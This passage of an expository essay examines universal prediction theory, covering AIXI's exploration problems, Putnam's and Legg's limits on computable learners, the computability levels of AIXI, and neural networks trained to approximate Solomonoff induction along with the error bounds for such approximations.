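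Leike and colleagues show that Thompson sampling isn't strongly optimal. In their example, one action reliably gives a reward of 1/2, and taking the other twice in a row gives nothing unless a better reward has become available since the last attempt. The agent can never rule out that this has just happened, so it keeps checking. The checks become rarer but never stop, and each time the agent again falls short of the best achievable reward.

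Thompson sampling can lose a lot of reward by exploring, even without any traps. Leike and colleagues consider a slot machine whose first arm gives a reward of 1 - ε. One unknown arm among the n others gives 1, and the rest give nothing. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, an agent that always pulls the first arm gets 1 less over 1,000 rounds than one that always pulls the best arm. Thompson sampling gets about 500 less because it spends rounds searching for the best arm.

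If the agent can recover from its mistakes and its discounting meets some mild conditions, Leike and colleagues prove that its average loss per step tends to 0. If it can't recover, asymptotic optimality is a weak guarantee. Being stuck in a trap doesn't count against the agent, just as it doesn't under Hutter's count of bad decisions. To be asymptotically optimal, the agent also has to try every trap, since any of them might contain a large reward.

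The same weakness affects Inq, the agent in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019). Leike and colleagues had left open whether an agent that acts partly at random can be strongly optimal, and Inq is an example of one that is. But according to the paper, an agent that destroys itself on the first step and gets no reward thereafter is also strongly optimal.

### Seeking knowledge instead of reward

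An agent that values knowledge for its own sake has no reason to fear the threat. Orseau introduced such *knowledge-seeking agents* in 2011, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* compares two versions. The *entropy-seeking* agent tries to make its observations as unpredictable as possible. The *information-seeking* agent, the version Catt describes, maximises expected information gain.

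The two are equivalent in deterministic environments but not in noisy ones. An entropy-seeking agent can watch coin flips forever, because each flip is a full bit of surprise, even though it learns nothing from them. Programs that stop without giving an answer can also mislead it. In one example, one action produces an observation only 10% of the time, but that observation reveals which of two environments is the true one. The other action produces an observation half the time but reveals nothing. The entropy-seeking agent scores the actions at 0.43 and 0.5 bits, so it picks the second.

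The information-seeking agent isn't distracted by noise. It eventually predicts the results of all actions correctly, including those it doesn't take, which AIXI may never do. But it gives up reward. In the example with the threat, it would ask in the first round regardless of the value of q, because it doesn't take the loss of all later rewards into account.

BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore designed in 2013, combines the two aims. It acts like AIXI most of the time, but explores like an information-seeking agent whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, which it gradually lowers. This makes it weakly optimal on any universal machine. But Leike and Hutter object that it must take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

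### Letting a mentor explore

Recent work has not resolved this conflict between exploring and staying safe. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* still treats the dogmatic prior as a problem for AIXI and suggests adding exploration such as Thompson sampling.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) instead describes an agent that maximises reward under a Bayesian prior but explores by handing control to mentors. The expected number of exploratory steps among the first T is at most a constant times T^(2/3) log T. If the constant were 1, the bound would be about 14% of the first million steps and 0.3% of the first trillion. The agent also hands over control for safety, but only for a limited number of steps in total.

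A mentor who knows which experiments are dangerous can avoid them, but Thompson sampling and BayesExp have no way to do so. The prior still matters because one of the paper's main guarantees depends on the prior weight of the true environment. The agent also needs mentors who can explore well, which is not an assumption in the theory of AIXI.

### Why imitators partly escape

A dogmatic prior harms an agent by making it avoid the evidence that would correct the prior. Ortega's agent can't avoid evidence, because a random gate determines when the world reveals an answer. Changing the universal machine therefore adds a limited number of expected mistakes, as it does for a predictor. A 1,000-bit interpreter adds at most 1,000 ln 2, or about 693, when the agent answers half the questions, and at most about 6,240 when it answers nine in ten. This limit would no longer be guaranteed if the agent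 could influence the gate.

Cohen and colleagues' imitator influences when it gets evidence, but it doesn't consider expected reward when deciding whether to ask the demonstrator. Its hypotheses describe what the demonstrator would do, not what happens to the imitator if it asks, so no threat of punishment can deter it from asking.

The machine still matters because it determines the prior weight w of the demonstrator's true policy and the weights of any misleading ones. If the designer keeps α proportional to w, the bound on queries grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴. A change of machine that makes the true policy's program 10 bits longer would then multiply the bound by at least 2^40, or about a trillion.

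If the designer doesn't lower α, the imitator can fail permanently. With the four functions and α = 1/20, it asked for the answer to question 5 and learned that it was 1. Suppose D's program takes 6 bits on another machine instead of 4. After the answers to questions 4 and 1 rule out C and B, D has 1/33 of the weight. This is below 1/20, so the imitator considers only A. Every time question 5 comes up, it wrongly answers 0 without asking. Solomonoff's predictor, on the same machine, would get question 5 wrong once.

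## Whether a computable learner can do as well

The bounds for Solomonoff's predictor assume a learner that can compute the universal mixture's forecasts, which no program can do. Sterkenburg doubts that the mixture is much use even as a method to approximate or as a standard for judging the methods that computers can run. But if f belongs to a suitably limited class, a computable learner can match the mixture's mistake bound.

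### A function that defeats a given learner

In 1963 Hilary Putnam attacked Rudolf Carnap's project of building a formal logic of induction. His argument shows that no computable predictor can make forecasts that converge to the truth on every computable sequence.

Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof. Suppose a predictor p meets both conditions. Because p is computable, a program can build a sequence one bit at a time by computing p's forecast from the bits so far and choosing a next bit to which p gives a probability of at most 1/2. The sequence is therefore computable, but p never gives the correct bit a probability above 1/2, so its forecasts don't converge. Its log loss is at least 1 bit per step, while a predictor that used the sequence's program would have no loss.

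The same construction works for functions. Let L be any computable learner that answers 0 or 1, and let the questions be 0, 1, 2 and so on. Define f(n) as the opposite of the answer L gives to n after seeing the correct answers to all earlier questions. Then f is total and computable, and L gets every question wrong.

Such a function can be very simple. Suppose L gives whichever answer has been more common so far, and 0 if there is a tie. L starts with 0, so f(0) is 1. L then answers 1, so f(1) is 0. The two answers are now tied, so L answers 0 and f(2) is 1. The pattern repeats, so f is 1 for even x and 0 for odd x, and L gets every value wrong.

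A program can also keep a randomized learner from doing better than guessing, as Legg points out in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). The program estimates the probability that the learner will give each answer, then makes the less likely one correct.

The program for f is the program for L plus a fixed number of instructions for reversing its answers, so K(f) is at most K(L) plus a constant. If L's program is 10,000 bits long, the universal mixture makes at most a little over 10,000 mistakes on f, while L makes infinitely many.

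This rules out a guarantee for every computable function, but it doesn't show that L does badly on functions anyone cares about. Each learner has its own f, and computing that f involves running the learner.

### Approximating the mixture from below

Sterkenburg presents Solomonoff induction, in Levin's rigorous form, as an attempt to escape Putnam's argument. It widens the class of computable distributions to *semi-computable* semimeasures, which a program can approximate from below with estimates that never fall. The universal mixture belongs to this larger class and dominates every member of it, so it seems to meet weakened versions of both conditions.

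A forecast is the ratio M(x1)/M(x), and a program can only approximate these two numbers with estimates that increase over time. As the estimates increase, the forecast can rise or fall, because it increases with M(x1) and decreases with M(x).

Sterkenburg proves that the mixture's forecasts aren't semi-computable, meaning that no program can approximate them from below. Suppose a program could. Then we could build a sequence by writing 1s until the program's lower bound on the probability of another 1 exceeds 1/2, adding a 0, and repeating this forever. Each run of 1s must end, because a sequence that continued with 1s forever would be computable, and the mixture's forecasts converge on every computable sequence. The sequence we build is also computable, but the mixture favours 1 just before every 0, so its forecasts don't converge, which contradicts the convergence theorem.

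Someone who has to predict by a deadline must stop approximating before then. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the rule and the approximation together form a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. Without a computable rule, nobody can carry out the method. Sterkenburg asks why, if computability no longer matters, we shouldn't simply mix over the computable distributions. That mixture is also reliable on every computable source, and its probabilities for the next symbol always sum to one.

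He concludes that there is no universal method of prediction. This seems right if the mixture is judged as a method. The mistake bound still holds, but for a predictor that nobody can run.

### Degrees of uncomputability

Some uncomputable quantities are easier to approximate than others. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, argue that an ideal agent should at least be *limit computable*, because otherwise it can't guide practical research. A program for a limit-computable quantity produces a series of estimates that converge to the right value. One can stop it at any time and use the latest estimate, but without knowing how good that estimate is. Approximating anything beyond this level would take a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that reveals whether any given program halts.

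| Object | Level | What a program can do with unlimited time |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that knows its computable environment and accepts nearly optimal actions | Computable | Find an action and stop |
| Solomonoff's prior, M(x) | Semi-computable | Produce estimates that never fall and converge to M(x) |
| The forecast M gives for the next symbol | Limit computable | Produce estimates that may rise or fall but eventually converge |
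| AIXI with a fixed last cycle, accepting nearly optimal actions | Limit computable | Change its choice finitely often and end on a nearly optimal action |
| AIXI with a fixed last cycle, insisting on an optimal action | Uncomputable, and at most one level above limit computable | Perhaps never settle on an action |
| AIXI with discounted rewards and no last cycle, in Hutter's original definition | Above limit computable | Not even settle reliably on nearly optimal actions |

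(Some of the results that place AIXI above a given level hold only for particular universal machines.)

Ties are one reason why AIXI is so hard to compute. If two actions have exactly the same value, a program's estimates may keep changing which one looks better. Accepting any nearly optimal action solves this problem. The other difficulty is that Hutter's original definition for unlimited lifetimes counts only futures in which the agent survives forever, which no finite computation can establish. Leike and Hutter show that defining value one step at a time instead makes a nearly optimal AIXI limit computable even when the lifetime is unlimited.

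A nearly optimal AIXI is therefore at the same level of computability as Solomonoff's forecasts. AIXI loses the useful mistake bound because it plans, but planning need not make the agent less computable.

### Learning everything up to a given complexity

A computable learner can't succeed on every function, but it might succeed on all those with short programs. Legg studies this question for sequences and counts a predictor as successful if it eventually stops making mistakes.

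For any n, a single program can learn to predict every sequence that has a program of at most n bits. This predictor contains one number, h, the count of programs of at most n bits that print infinite sequences. To predict bit k + 1, it runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 bits. Of those h programs, it takes the first in alphabetical order whose first k bits match the data, and predicts that program's next bit. A program that prints only finitely many bits can cause errors only for a while, so the predictor is eventually always right.

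Storing h takes roughly n + 2 log2 n bits, or about 114 bits when n is 100, so the predictor is slightly more complex than the most complex sequences it has to learn.

Legg proves that a predictor p that succeeds on every sequence of complexity up to n must itself take about n bits or more. The sequence built to make p fail must have a complexity above n, and it is at most a constant number of bits more complex than p.

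This also shows that no algorithm can calculate h from n. If one could, the predictor would only have to store n, which takes far fewer than n bits.

Legg also shows that, for large n, no fixed consistent system of axioms can prove that any particular program is such a predictor. Otherwise, a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found one, then print the predictor. That short program would be a description of the predictor far shorter than n bits. He estimates that such proofs become impossible when n is around 1,000.

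Legg concludes that a computable theory of prediction can't be both elegant and highly general. By contrast, Solomonoff's mixture has a short definition because it doesn't have to be computable. But Legg's result concerns learning *every* sequence up to a given complexity. A predictor that always answers 0 succeeds on arbitrarily complex sequences, provided they are all zeros from some point on. Similarly, a simple learner may do well on the complex functions people meet in practice, if those functions have structure it can detect.

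### Learning within a time limit

The sequences that require complex predictors are also extremely slow to compute. Legg shows that one short program succeeds on every sequence whose nth bit, from some point on, takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute. The method resembles Papazov and Flammarion's search under a time limit, except that after n bits of data it runs every program of at most n bits for 2^(n+1) steps.

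With a limit of 2^n and 20 bits of data, the search can already take about 4 trillion steps. Any other computable limit would also work. The title of a 2012 paper by Jörg Zimmermann and Armin Cremers sums up this idea as "you can learn what you can bound".

A time limit also makes it possible to compute a mixture. One example is a mixture of the functions that some program can compute in *linear time*, meaning within c × (length of the question) steps for some fixed number c. An algorithm can list every pair of a program and a value of c, run each program with that limit, and count its answer as 0 if time runs out. Every pair then gives an answer, so no probability is lost. To approximate a forecast, the algorithm works through the list until the total weight of the pairs it hasn't run is tiny compared with the weight of those it has run that fit the data.

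Dominance holds as before, so if f's program and its value of c together take 110 bits, this computable learner makes at most about 110 mistakes. For linear-time functions, then, a computable learner can do essentially as well as the universal mixture, apart from the few bits needed to specify c.

The learner itself can't run in linear time. If it did, the function built to defeat it would also run in linear time when its answers come in order, and a slightly larger class would defeat the learner. Legg points out that his lower limit also holds for measures of complexity that include running time, because reversing an answer takes almost no extra time. A learner therefore can't be much faster than the slowest functions it is guaranteed to learn.

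The linear-time version of Cohen and colleagues' imitator is computable for the same reason, but its guarantees hold only if the demonstrator's policy also runs in linear time. A demonstrator who compares every possible route before choosing one may well take longer than that.

### Two replies that conflict

Neth argues that defenders of Solomonoff induction can't use both their replies to two objections. The first objection is that forecasts depend on the universal machine, and defenders reply that mixtures based on different machines come to agree as data accumulate. The second is that no program can compute the forecasts, and defenders reply that programs can approximate the mixture.

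The first reply works because all universal mixtures agree about which events have probability zero, but computable approximations may not agree. Putnam's construction shows that every computable probability distribution gives probability zero to some computable sequence, because the probability of the sequence's bits so far at least halves at each step after the first. Different approximations can give probability zero to different sequences.

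For example, suppose one predictor treats every bit as a fair coin flip, while another gives probability 1/2 to "all zeros" and 1/2 to coin flips. After ten zeros, the first still gives 0 and 1 equal probability for the next bit, and gives probability 0 to every later bit being 0. The second gives that outcome probability 1024/1025. Each additional zero increases their disagreement, even though both see the same evidence. Neth cites a 2018 theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart which implies that when one prior gives positive probability to something another gives probability 0, the first must give some probability to this kind of polarisation.

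If we accept only approximations that agree about what is impossible, they will all rule out some computable sequence in advance. Solomonoff's theory was supposed to avoid assumptions of that kind.

Neth considers the objection that a reasoner could hold the true Solomonoff prior and use approximations only for calculation. Neth replies that a physical agent can probably only represent and act on a computable prior, so it isn't clear what it would mean for such an agent to hold the Solomonoff prior.

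The dilemma is serious for anyone who wants a prior with no assumptions beyond computability, but less so for someone willing to assume more. For example, two mixtures over the linear-time functions, with different positive weights, are both computable and rule out the same events, so they come to agree.

### Whether the mixture is a useful standard

In 1997 Solomonoff called his theory a kind of "gold standard" for systems that learn from data. An ideal can be useful even if nobody can reach it, just as a standard of perfect rationality might guide people who reason imperfectly.

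Sterkenburg objects that "approximate the mixture" is almost empty advice. For any computable predictor, one can design a universal machine that, within some time limit, runs only that predictor, so the predictor counts as an approximation of the mixture for that machine. No approximation is reliable on every computable source, which is the property that made the mixture attractive. He thinks the advice then amounts to considering as many hypotheses as possible. He would rather have researchers study the assumptions built into each learning method and ask when they hold.

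Defenders now answer that training can make the standard measurable. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, consider a neural network that learns to predict sequences from many sources. The Bayesian mixture of those sources, with each weighted by how often it appears in training, has the lowest possible average log loss. A network that reaches this minimum therefore gives the mixture's forecasts without being programmed to use Bayes' rule. Any excess over the minimum measures how far a network is from the ideal.

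This answers part of Sterkenburg's objection, because once the machine is fixed, one approximation can be measurably better than another. It doesn't help us choose the machine.

### Networks trained on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on sequences generated by random programs. Solomonoff's prior is the distribution of a universal machine's outputs when it reads coin flips as its program, so training on such outputs pushes a network towards the predictions of Solomonoff induction without anyone having to calculate them.

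The programs used a simple language with seven instructions. Each ran for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and could print up to 256 symbols. The networks came in five designs and three sizes, and each network trained on 500,000 batches of 128 sequences. The designs included transformers, which most language models use, and LSTMs, an older design that reads one symbol at a time.

Most random programs print nothing interesting. Drawing instructions from a different distribution made interesting programs 137 times as common. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that under mild conditions the resulting prior is still universal, because it is the Solomonoff prior of some other machine. This is convenient for training, but by choosing the distribution, the experimenters also choose the machine.

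| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Sources for which an exact Bayesian predictor is computable, after training on such sources | The largest transformers and LSTMs matched the exact predictor |
| The same sources, with sequences four times as long as in training | LSTMs got somewhat worse and transformers failed, while the exact predictor has no such problem |
| Outputs of random programs | Larger networks did better, and all beat a limit based on the length of the program behind each output |
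| 15 tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings, after training only on random programs | Transformers showed a small gain in accuracy |

The first result is the best evidence that training can produce a Bayesian mixture, but the sources were far simpler than arbitrary programs. For random programs, nobody can calculate the ideal forecasts, and the limit that the networks beat is loose, so beating it doesn't show how close they came to Solomonoff's mixture. The 15 tasks come closest to learning an unknown function, since the network sees questions and answers in one sequence and only its answers count towards the score. The gain there was real but small. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee that their networks are universal in the way Solomonoff induction is.

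*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) replicated the basic finding. Networks trained on random computation could predict several simple datasets they had never seen, and larger networks did better. It also extended the method to real-world data, where this training made later learning faster and improved generalisation.

Networks trained on human data provide related evidence. Genewein and colleagues report that Chinchilla 70B, a language model trained only on text, compressed image patches to 48.0% of their original size, compared with 61.7% for the image format PNG. This suggests that the model had learned patterns that aren't specific to text. But Kolmogorov complexity includes the length of the whole program, and when the model's size is included, standard compressors do better on the gigabyte of data in the test. The same review also cites a finding by Falck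 and colleagues that large language models systematically violate a condition that exact Bayesian predictors satisfy.

Good compression also does not show that a network weights programs by length. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that a compressor can favour statistically simple strings without approximating Kolmogorov complexity. The digits of pi, for example, look random to ordinary statistical tests, but a short program can generate them.

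*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) compares the networks' preference for simple functions with Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg replies that this preference matches one particular compression method. He finds that interesting as a fact about networks, but sees no reason to treat the preference as a stand-in for a universal preference for simplicity.

### A small average gap can hide large errors

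*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) shows that a network whose average log loss is only slightly above the ideal mixture's could still do far worse than the mixture on a particular source.

Let η be the network's excess log loss in bits, on average over whole sequences drawn from the mixture. Let w be the weight of the true source. The total expected squared error on that source is at most

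1.10 × (log2(1/w) + η/w).

The ideal mixture has a limit of about 0.69 × log2(1/w), so the increase comes from the term η/w. For a source with weight 2^-20 and an η of 0.01 bits, the limit rises from about 14 to about 11,500. For a source with weight 2^-100, the limit exceeds 10^28, which is too large to be a useful guarantee.

Li and Teng prove that errors of this order can occur. Suppose the opening of a sequence appears in only one training sequence in a million, and a predictor is changed to treat the 10,000 bits after that opening as coin flips. Each changed forecast adds at most 1 bit of log loss, but only in one sequence in a million, so the average loss per sequence rises by at most 0.01 bits. On the rare sequence, all 10,000 forecasts are useless, and the total squared error is at least 5,000.

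The weighted average of the excess squared error over sources is at most 0.69 × η, or about 0.007 in this example. A network can therefore do very well on a broad set of tests and still fail badly on a rare function.

Changing the universal machine also loosens the error bound more for a trained approximation than for the exact mixture. For the exact mixture, a difference of c bits between machines adds at most about c to the mistake bound. For a trained approximation, Li and Teng's bound on the average error under the new machine's weights includes a term proportional to 4^c × η, so a difference of 10 bits multiplies η by about a million.

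More training on the functions that matter would reduce the risk. If a fraction λ of the training sequences comes from some family of functions, the extra term for that family is proportional to η/λ, however rare the family was before. When λ is 10%, η/λ is only 10η. This fits Sterkenburg's advice, since the designer has to decide which functions are worth learning.

An agent has a further problem, because its own choices determine which forecasts it needs. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) extends the analysis to this case. Let κ be the largest factor by which the agent's policy makes any situation more common than it was in training. For infinitely many computable environments μ, the excess error can be of the order of κ × η × 2^K(μ). If the agent often takes an action that was a thousand times rarer in training, the error can be a thousand times larger.

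The two kinds of rarity don't always multiply. If nothing the agent has seen distinguishes the true environment from the others, the true environment's low weight adds nothing to the error. But the worst cases can occur even with computable predictors. Suwandi shows that for each of these environments, some computable predictor has an error of this size over a suitable number of steps.

If the training policy never took a particular action, the training loss does not constrain the model's predictions for that action. A planner will tend to choose such an action whenever the model overestimates its reward.
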